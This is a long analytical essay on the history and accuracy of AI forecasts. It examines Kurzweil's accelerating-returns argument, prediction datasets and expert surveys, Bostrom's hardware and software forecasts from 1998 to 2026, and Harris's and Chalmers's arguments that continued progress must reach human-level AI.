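| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Computing trend and brain research | Open |
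| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Computing trend | Open; only the computing power has a measure |

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance speeds up the next, in the evolution of life as well as in technology. Any single technology follows an S-shaped curve until it reaches its limits, and then another takes over. Engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the price of computing fell throughout.

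He also gave the argument in equations. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power that a dollar buys. If power is proportional to knowledge, then *V* = *aW*. If computers help people to gain knowledge, then d*W*/d*t* = *bV*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then let spending on computers grow exponentially too, as e^(*ct*), so that

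d*W*/d*t* = *ab*·e^(*ct*)·*W*, and *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*ab*/*c*)(e^(*ct*) − 1)].

This is an exponential of an exponential. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but *W* is finite at every date, so the equation has no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil therefore had to choose a threshold to get a year from it.

The prediction that doubling times keep shrinking can be checked, and early figures supported it. Moravec found that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months in the late 1990s. That acceleration has not continued. Moravec mentioned a $1,600 laptop that ran at just over 500 million instructions a second. Compared with the 2022 graphics card at the same price, that is about 17 doublings in 23 years, or one every sixteen months. (The comparison is rough, and it flatters the card, which needs a computer around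 it.)

Reaching Kurzweil's figure for the mid-2040s would take about 41 more doublings after 2022, or one every seven months. At one doubling every sixteen months, it would take until the late 2070s. This weakens his calculation for 2045, but not necessarily the forecast of superhuman machines, which may need far less computing power than he assumed.

### The chart of milestones

To show that the law is older than computers, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between events shrinks towards zero as the line approaches the present.

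Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in 2006 that such a chart would point to "now" whenever somebody drew it. This happens because people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian lists one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago. The gaps are 900 and 90 years, each nine tenths of the age of the older event, so the points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. A historian in the year 1005 who chose events the same way would get the same line, converging on 1005.

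In the same book Kurzweil had answered the suspicion that he picked events to fit. He plotted fifteen independent lists of milestones, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This is a good reply to that suspicion, but it doesn't answer Kelly, because all fifteen lists come from people of roughly the same period, who would share a bias towards recent events. A better test would plot lists compiled in, say, 1750 and 1900 to see whether the lines converge on different dates.

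The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected most of the lists, found that an S-shaped curve fitted the data about as well as an exponential one. On the S-shaped curve, the rate of change was already near its peak, so someone could accept the milestones without accepting Kurzweil's forecast. The price of computing is better evidence for Kurzweil, because a machine's cost and speed don't depend on anyone's judgment in hindsight.

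### Ninety-five predictions

A handful of famous forecasts might be unrepresentative. The largest attempt to collect the rest is Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year given for a 50% chance if there was one, and otherwise the year in the text, even if the prediction was for machines slightly above or below human level.

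Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. They also found some support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster made them. These included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%), and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

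Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached the date. In that column, "expert authority" meant that an expert had given a judgement without explaining it, or that a layman had relied on such a judgement. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

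Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So the groups do differ, although each is small. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* also found AGI researchers more optimistic than other AI researchers, often by decades. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, but people who expect success soon are also more likely to choose that line of work, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

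AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey averages and statements about other subjects, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people before and after 2000 predicted that human-level AI would arrive in a similar number of years. Six forecasts from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, all of them under the median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it 1.6% of the time.

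These forecasts also come from people who chose to make them public, and AI Impacts (2015) noted that someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to do so. Surveys, which also reach people who would not have volunteered a date, give medians roughly a decade later than public statements by similar groups. Simon and Minsky are remembered partly because their predictions were bolder than their colleagues'. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed several dozen computer scientists, and their answers imply that most did not expect human-level machines by 2014.

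### Do forecasters predict their own rescue?

A popular explanation for early dates is that forecasters hope AI will arrive in time to save them from death. The idea began with Pattie Maes of MIT, who compared public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. She reported that the dates matched. Kevin Kelly later named this the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept her data.

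The evidence on human-level AI counts against the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people tend to predict a technology will arrive just before they die. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, older forecasters should also expect a shorter wait, but in the cleaned data the correlation between age and waiting time is −0.017, practically zero. The law might still apply to predictions of mind copying, which would save a person's life much more directly. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029, the year he predicts for human-level AI, but a single matching date is poor evidence of wishful thinking.

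### Judging a forecast made now

These failures do not show that current forecasts will fail as well, because every expired forecast of a first event is wrong until the event happens. If the event happens, even a forecaster who says every year that it is twenty years away will have been right once. In 1902 every expired forecast of powered flight had been wrong, but that was no reason to expect another century without aeroplanes.

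We can learn more about forecasting methods from the predictions that failed. Simon and Minsky generalised from programs that did a few impressive things, and their predictions were wrong by decades. Anybody who now argues that a system will soon do every job because it succeeds at mathematics is making a similar inference, and needs to explain why the remaining tasks are not much harder. Moravec's calculation did better, but only as a forecast of hardware. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that forecasters who infer human-level AI from enough computing power must also show that no new insight is needed, and that many had not.

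They also argued that experts forecast badly when they get no feedback, and people predicting AI in 1970 or 2000 usually got none. Forecasters today can publish predictions about the next year's systems and then check whether they were right. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made predictions for 2009 that could be checked in a similar way, and Armstrong, Sotala and Óhéigeartaigh used them as a case study. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged fewer than half of them correct, while Kurzweil judged 86% correct. Even frequent feedback is of limited use when the wording of a prediction allows that much disagreement.

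Recent forecasts also don't all put the event twenty years away. The median date in the March 2026 Metaculus estimate was only six and a half years ahead, so the old pattern can't explain it, though forecasters before 1980 were unusually optimistic too. Kurzweil's bet is due at the end of 2029, and Vinge's window closes a year later. These will be the first forecasts in the table to test whether a hardware trend can predict when machine intelligence will arrive as well as it predicted when computers would become cheap.

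## Bostrom's forecasts from 1998 to 2026

The claim that Nick Bostrom predicted superintelligence by 2033 refers to his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. Bostrom used the same hardware trend as Moravec and Vinge, but he also argued at some length about where the software would come from and guessed how long it would take. The hardware and software forecasts turned out very differently, so it makes sense to score them separately.

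### How much computing a brain does

Bostrom got his upper estimate by counting signals. He assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 synapses (connections to other cells) each, that each synapse carries 100 signals a second, and that a signal contains about 5 bits. Multiplying these gives

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

bits a second. He wrote this as 10¹⁷ and treated it as the number of operations a second that a computer would need. He thought the true figure could not be much higher. Tracking the timing of signals ten times more finely would multiply it by ten, but he judged his other inputs to be too high already. A factor of ten is also only 3.3 doublings, which would delay the date by three to five years.

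Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's computing power was Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, scaled up from the retina. Spread over 10¹¹ neurons, that allows 1,000 operations a second for each, far too few to simulate every signal, so engineers would have to replace groups of about 1,000 neurons with a short program that did the same job. Bostrom expected the cortex to be easier to compress in this way than the retina, because evolution has probably optimised simple jobs like detecting edges more thoroughly than abstract thought.

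But writing the short program requires knowing what the group of neurons computes. Bostrom conceded that unless engineers could build such modules without first building a whole brain, the savings would come only after they had human-level AI. His lowest hardware estimate therefore depends on the most neuroscience, and his earliest hardware dates are of little use without an early date for the software.

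### When computers would reach it

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The number of doublings from that speed to a target speed is log₂(target ÷ 1.5 × 10¹²), and Bostrom considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

| Operations a second | Doublings needed | Year if doubling takes 12 months | Year if doubling takes 18 months | Bostrom's range | Year reached |
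|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | not given separately | 2020 |

Bostrom's dates for 10¹⁷ fit 2.5 × 10¹⁷ exactly, but are a year or two late for 10¹⁷ itself. He seems to have rounded the number for print and calculated with the unrounded one.

The hardware forecast was right. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. On Linpack, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ two years later. The record doubled about every 13 months up to the 2005 postscript and about every 17 months between then and Summit, so both of his doubling times were reasonable.

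Bostrom was a little lucky with the second target, 10¹⁷. He had warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, that is, after 2012, and all his dates for this target are later than that.

Bostrom also allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines as powerful as the best in the world, but they hardly had to wait. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a computer with 10,000 graphics processors. Processors of that generation each did roughly 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, or about 10¹⁸ together.

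None of this confirms that 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁷ operations a second are enough for human-level intelligence. Supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2005 without reaching human-level intelligence, but that doesn't refute the figure, because nobody had the compressed brain software it depends on.

The 2005 postscript also gives a much higher estimate, based on the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, which planned to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in detail on a computer doing about 2.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a hundred times his old upper estimate. (His own count of 10¹¹ neurons would give 2 × 10²⁰. His figure fits 10¹⁰ neurons, which is closer to the number in the cortex alone.) The fastest machine in the 2025 rankings did about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so on this estimate the hardware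 does not exist yet. Bostrom considered this estimate an upper bound, since a machine could be intelligent without copying the chemistry of each cell.

### The fifteen-year guess about software

Bostrom doubted that typing in knowledge by hand would lead to human-level AI. His example was CYC, an encyclopaedia of facts and rules that a team had been entering for over a decade. He wanted a machine that learned from experience as a child does, and proposed building one by copying the way the brain learns. That required the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure for the network, and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already supply.

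Bostrom worried most about the brain's initial structure, because if each human ability depended on its own intricate inborn wiring, engineers would have to copy millions of years of evolution piece by piece. He argued that human abilities probably don't depend on such wiring. When researchers rerouted the visual input of newborn ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. If it starts out as a fairly general learning device, neuroscientists need to discover only a few principles.

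He thought there might be as few as two or three learning rules, and that researchers were close to knowing them. How close was "a wild guess: something like fifteen years", so about 2012. His main support for the number was that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and had already come a long way. (Elsewhere in the paper he suggested that the knowledge needed for the compressed version might come by 2004 to 2008, which is hard to reconcile with 2012.)

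Bostrom saw two problems with backpropagation, the method engineers were already using to train neural networks. Backpropagation works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. It also needed somebody to supply the correct output for every example, which he thought feasible only for narrow, well-defined tasks.

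This was his least accurate forecast. In 2012, the year he had picked, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network of 650,000 artificial neurons, which they had trained by backpropagation on two graphics cards. Companies now use backpropagation to train language models with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. They don't need people to supply the correct answers, because they train the network to predict the next word of existing text, which already contains that word. Later stages of training use human judgements, but most of the learning does not depend on them.

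Meanwhile neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex learns, and nobody built these systems by copying it. So 2012 is right only by coincidence.

Bostrom deserves credit for favoring learning over hand-entered rules when many AI researchers would not have. His evidence from ferrets and Braille suggested that one general learning procedure could acquire very different skills if it had the right input. Engineers have since found the same thing with a procedure he had dismissed.

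### What "the case for" meant

In the abstract of the 1998 paper, Bostrom offered a "case for" expecting superhuman AI by about 2033, but he didn't show how he arrived at that date. He may have started from his latest hardware date, 2024, and added the ten years for the hardware to reach AI researchers, which gives 2034.

Bostrom's argument depends on two claims besides those about hardware and software. He held that people would choose to build superintelligence, because each step towards it brings benefits and there is no natural place to stop, and that human-level machines would soon lead to far more capable ones. A person could find each step likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each of four steps had an 80% chance of being completed in time, given the ones before, the chance of completing all four would be about 41%.

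In a postscript of March 2008, Bostrom said that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that there was also a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%. The paper's conclusion partly supports him, since he called the hardware "likely" there but wrote only that it was "not implausible" that the software principles would be known in time. Still, he took ten years to clarify the point, and readers understandably took the abstract for a forecast.

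"Less than 50%" is also a weak claim. Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 2% could both make it, so whatever happens by 2033, we will learn little about Bostrom's judgement.

### Fifty years instead of thirty-five

Two years after the paper's revision, Bostrom made a more modest claim in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), which the journal *Futures* printed in 2003. He considered human-level AI rather than superintelligence, and wrote that such AI "might well appear within the next half century". He asked readers only to take the possibility seriously. He admitted that the problem might be too hard for human brains ever to solve, but thought that assuming AI was thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming it was near. He wrote that anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption.

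The hardware forecast in this article was accurate because two errors cancelled out. Using a "conservative" doubling time of two years, Bostrom said that supercomputers would reach the upper estimate for the brain, 10¹⁷, before 2019, and Summit did so in 2018. But his calculation works only if it starts from Blue Gene, which IBM expected to finish around 2005 with a speed of over 10¹⁵. (Starting from the best machine of 2000, at 10¹³, two-year doublings would take until about 2027.) In October 2005, Blue Gene had about a quarter of that speed, and two-year doublings from there would have reached 10¹⁷ only around the start of 2023. Computers then improved faster than Bostrom had assumed.

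For software, Bostrom kept the plan to imitate the brain and added a second route. Tiny machines might one day take a preserved brain apart and record every neuron and synapse, so that a computer could run a copy. This would not require understanding how thinking works, but it would require technology that nobody had in 2000 or has now. He also wrote that there might be other, possibly faster ways that nobody had thought of yet. This remark has held up better than anything else he wrote about software in those years, although the faster way was a method he already knew.

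### Asking the experts

Bostrom next collected other people's forecasts. In 2012 and 2013, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to four groups. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), they explained that they wanted to avoid the term "human level" because it tends to provoke resistance. They asked instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist.

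| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
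| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians. Three of the four groups gave 2048 or 2050 as the date for even odds. The overall figure in the bottom row, which people usually quote, is 2040 because 72 of the 170 replies (42%) came from the AGI conferences, whose participants had already committed themselves to building general AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), a follow-up survey, noted that this group was the largest and the keenest to reply. For the views of leading AI researchers in 2013, 2050 is the better figure, though only 29 of them answered.

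AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most cited authors, the same years as for the whole sample. The survey paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070 for that group.

The response rate of 31% is a more serious weakness. Müller and Bostrom told invitees that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and pleaded with those who found the exercise futile to answer anyway. We can't tell how many such people deleted the email, but they would probably have given later dates. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences that supplied the first two groups, so about two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended their events.

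The mean year for even odds was 2081, later than the median, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none before 2012. They could also answer "never", as seven did for the 50% question and 28 (16.5%) did for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. If they also left them out of the medians, the median year for the 90% question is too early, because counting the 28 as later than any date would move the median to roughly the 60th percentile of those who gave a year.

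Some replies are hard to make sense of. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to get people to think about what it would involve. About thirty people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Since only seven then said the chance would never reach 50%, most of the thirty must have given a year anyway or skipped the question.

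The same list shows that few experts foresaw the route engineers took. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, while 40% chose artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. Today's systems depend on the last three together. A third of respondents chose methods that were "currently completely unknown". Nearly half of the AGI group chose copying a whole brain, the second route in Bostrom's article, but none of the most cited authors did.

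Wording and audience matter a great deal in such surveys, as an older poll that Müller and Bostrom printed shows. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people predicted when machines would first be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another fifty said it would never happen. Hardly anybody said never in 2013, but the question that year was about most jobs rather than every aspect of human intelligence.

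The survey agrees fairly well with Bostrom's own postscript. A straight line between 10% in 2022 and 50% in 2040 gives about a one-in-three chance of HLMI by 2033, and superintelligence by that date would be less likely still. This estimate is rough, because each median may come from a different person. Respondents thought superintelligence would probably come some years after HLMI, with a median probability of 10% that it would follow within two years and 75% within thirty. The most cited authors gave 50% for thirty years, and the AGI group gave 90%.

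Bostrom used the survey in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and was again careful about dates. He wrote that human-level machine intelligence had a substantial chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but might come much sooner or much later. He thought the experts were too confident, because their answers left only a 10% chance that it would not exist by 2075. The book was about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, though many readers remember it as a warning that superintelligence was near. The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) observed that he rarely made concrete predictions.

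### What he has said since 2025

Bostrom's tone changed as AI systems improved. In September 2025 Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* reported that he had told the *London Standard* "it's all happening now" and that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI. He also said that year that nobody could now exclude its arrival within a year or two. This is a real change from his earlier request that readers keep an open mind about 2050, but it is not a prediction for 2027, because someone can decline to exclude an outcome they consider only 5% likely.

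By August 2026 the home page of Bostrom's website described the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off". He gave no year or probability. His 2008 postscript is more informative than anything he has said recently, judged by the four questions asked of forecasts at the start, because it at least gives an event, a deadline and a limit on the probability.

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked when people should launch superintelligence, given that it might kill everybody or might cure ageing, rather than when it will arrive. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if a launch succeeded and their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Launching at once raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone,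 which is true for any *x* below about 97%. When he added the option of waiting while researchers made the launch safer, the best delay was less than ten years in most of the cases he tried.

He acknowledged that these numbers count only the interests of people alive today. Somebody who also cares about future generations would wait much longer. He treated the date as partly a matter of choice, whereas in 1998 he had argued that profit, curiosity and military rivalry would probably carry development forward even if nobody could guarantee its safety. If governments or companies can agree to wait, a curve of computing power can at most give the earliest date.

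Bostrom declined to define AGI or superintelligence precisely in the working paper because his argument did not depend on exactly where the line fell, though a forecast of their arrival would. In Watson's *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, an interview in French, he said that systems close to human level already existed, and mentioned their natural language and grasp of human concepts. He didn't specify which people or tasks he had in mind. He was glad that progress had been gradual, because people find it easier to take superintelligence seriously when they see AI improve every year. A sudden discovery that led to superintelligence very quickly would have left them much less time to prepare.

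Bostrom gave his most specific assessment of current AI when he discussed whether the singularity had arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), a round-up of reactions to Altman's claim that it had, quoted him from an interview with *Business Insider*. He compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller glides across the event horizon and can never return, but "everything still seems the same as before". If that is right, people could not tell from daily life that a singularity had begun. Altman's claim could then be true even if life seemed ordinary, and remarkable events would be only weak evidence for it.

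Bostrom was more definite about the machines themselves. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. He compared using one to working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Engineers have not yet built this part of his earlier software plan. In 2000 he had imagined a machine with a toddler's ability to learn from experience, which people would then educate to adulthood. Today's systems get most of their education before anyone uses them, and notes from earlier conversations only partly make up for that. An employer could test for continual learning, without settling what a singularity is, by giving a system the same job for a year and checking whether it improved.

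## The argument that steady improvement must reach the human level

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) called human-level machines "very likely" as long as science and technology keep advancing, but added that he had no strong opinion about how long they would take. Moravec and Kurzweil predicted a year by extending a trend. Someone who claims only that machines will eventually reach the human level must instead show that they can't keep improving and still fall short of it.

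### Harris: any progress is enough

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told a TED audience that anyone who doubts superintelligent AI must find a fault in one of these assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand at the peak of intelligence, and probably not near it.

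Harris's evidence that matter can think is the brain, which is made of atoms and thinks flexibly about many subjects. He expected people to keep improving machines because intelligence helps with problems they want to solve, such as curing Alzheimer's and understanding economies. To show that intelligence can exceed ours, he asked the audience to picture a line running from a chicken through an ordinary person to von Neumann, and said that it very probably extends much further. He needs this last assumption to argue that machines will surpass us, but the claims about information processing and continued improvement are enough to argue that they will equal us.

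Harris thought the speed of improvement did not matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". He imagined two doors. Behind one, hardware and software stop improving for good, which he thought would take something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact. Behind the other, they improve every year until machines are smarter than people. Some AI researchers had said there was no need to worry because such machines were fifty or a hundred years away. Harris called that a non sequitur, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build them safely.

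This is a good reply to those researchers, but it works only because fifty years is short. If machines needed fifty thousand years, any progress would still be enough to reach the human level eventually, but hardly anyone would feel they had to start preparing. Harris's case for urgency therefore depends on a rough date, which his assumptions don't include.

### Chalmers: before long, absent defeaters

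The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, claimed more carefully that there will be AI before long, absent defeaters. By "AI" he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. A defeater is anything, such as a disaster or a decision not to try, that prevents intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings.

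Chalmers defines a defeater narrowly because if the term covered anything that might prevent human-level AI, his claim would be true whatever happened. A war that closes every laboratory counts as a defeater, so it wouldn't disprove his claim. But the claim is false if people aren't clever enough to build such a machine.

Chalmers estimated the date separately. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100. He did not base these dates on hardware trends, because he believed the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

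### Rising without arriving

Suppose people score 100 on some test, machines score 50, and every year machines close half of the remaining gap. The machines score 75 after one year, then 87.5, then 93.75. They keep improving forever but never reach 100, so Harris's statement that any progress is enough is false as it stands.

Steady improvement would have to reach the human level if the gains were equal, since a machine that gains five points a year closes a gap of 50 points in ten years. It would also reach that level if the gains shrank slowly enough. For example, gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to a total that grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

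The table gives the time a machine needs to close a gap if it gains half a point in the first year.

| Gap | Same gain every year | Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 points | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 5 points | 10 years | 226 years | never |
| 10 points | 20 years | about 33,600 years | never |

After two years, a machine has gained 0.83 points if its gains follow the middle pattern and 0.75 if they halve each year, so an observer could hardly tell from early progress which pattern it was on. The middle column is also a problem for the view that only arrival matters, because the machine closes a gap of ten points but takes about six times as long as writing has existed.

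Continued improvement therefore leads to the human level only if machines and people can be compared on a common scale, the gains add up to at least the gap between them, and nothing permanently stops the work.

A ranking of machines and people by intelligence is enough to tell whether a machine has passed a person, though some people doubt that a single such ranking exists. Chalmers pointed out that an argument about how much intelligence grows may succeed on one measure and fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Switching to logarithms doesn't change which of two scores is larger, so it can't change whether a machine has passed a person. But the same past gains may look equal on one scale and shrinking on another, so it is risky to judge from the shape of a graph whether machines will reach the human level.

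### Programs that ran out of steam

Gains have often faded in the history of AI. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the AI researcher John Storrs Hall described decades of programs meant to learn and improve themselves. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest, but they seemed to work well and then stopped making progress. Many researchers concluded that no machine can improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy".

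Hall also made an argument from animals. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build a machine as clever as themselves, however long they work on it. Harris therefore needs some reason to think that persistence is enough for humans.

Hall thought the scientific community was the best reason to believe that improvement can continue. One scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but scientists working together over centuries have no obvious limit to what they can learn, because they replace their theories when the old ones stop working. He also pointed to evolution, which might have been expected to stall at single-celled life but did not.

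Hall was asking whether a machine could improve itself without limit, but the comparison with science fits machines that people improve even better. Engineers can switch to another method when the gains from one fade, which AM could not do. But someone still has to find the next method, and Chalmers conceded that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that the pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and then been disappointed.

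In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his earlier paper. In one of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that improvements beyond the human level might shrink towards a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as at least a fixed size, δ. If the same rule applied below the human level, machines would close a gap *G* in at most *G*/δ steps, rounded up. This definition excludes the halving pattern, but it doesn't show that engineers can keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers accepted that a critic could still question whether the next step will always be possible.

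Chalmers's idea of an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, doesn't show that steady improvement must reach the human level either. He used it to argue that if a human-level machine exists, a better one will follow soon. He relied on the brain to argue that machines can reach the human level in the first place.

### Copying the brain

Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI runs as follows:

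1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine, in this sense, is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Bostrom's 2000 article described a way to copy the brain using tiny machines. His 2014 version instead used microscopes, which would photograph thin slices of a frozen brain.

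This argument is much less vulnerable to fading gains because it requires only an approximate emulation. If each new emulation removes half of the remaining errors, some errors will always remain, but an emulation with a few errors could still have roughly normal human intelligence, as a person who slept badly does. The human level would then lie below the limit that the emulations approach, as in the top row of the table, and they would pass it after a finite number of improvements.

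Several critics have denied that a computer could do what a brain does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers thinks both are wrong, and he noted that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system. If Penrose is right, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same quantum processes. The argument would fail if something non-physical steered the brain and nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not consider the matter settled.

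The philosopher John Searle objected that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind or understanding anything. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That is reasonable in a forecast, since a machine that did everything people do would change the world whether or not it understood what it was doing. Other commentators worried that AI would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could give it a robot body or simulate its surroundings too, though this would take more computing power. He added that his argument does not depend on equating intelligence with information processing, an assumption that Harris needs.

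The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that people would need complete knowledge of themselves before they could design a machine more intelligent than a human. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain by brute force, then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy.

Copying a brain without understanding it is harder than it sounds, because somebody must decide which details to copy. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) shows how much that decision affects the computation needed. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. A model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million, and one that also divides the cell into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Engineers who don't know which details affect thinking must either include them all or guess.

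When another commentator suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate, Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for any remaining structure in the brain and a third for the body and its environment, which takes the total to about 2300. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". A person could therefore accept his whole argument and still think every date in the previous sections much too early.

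### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Moravec had made the same point by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

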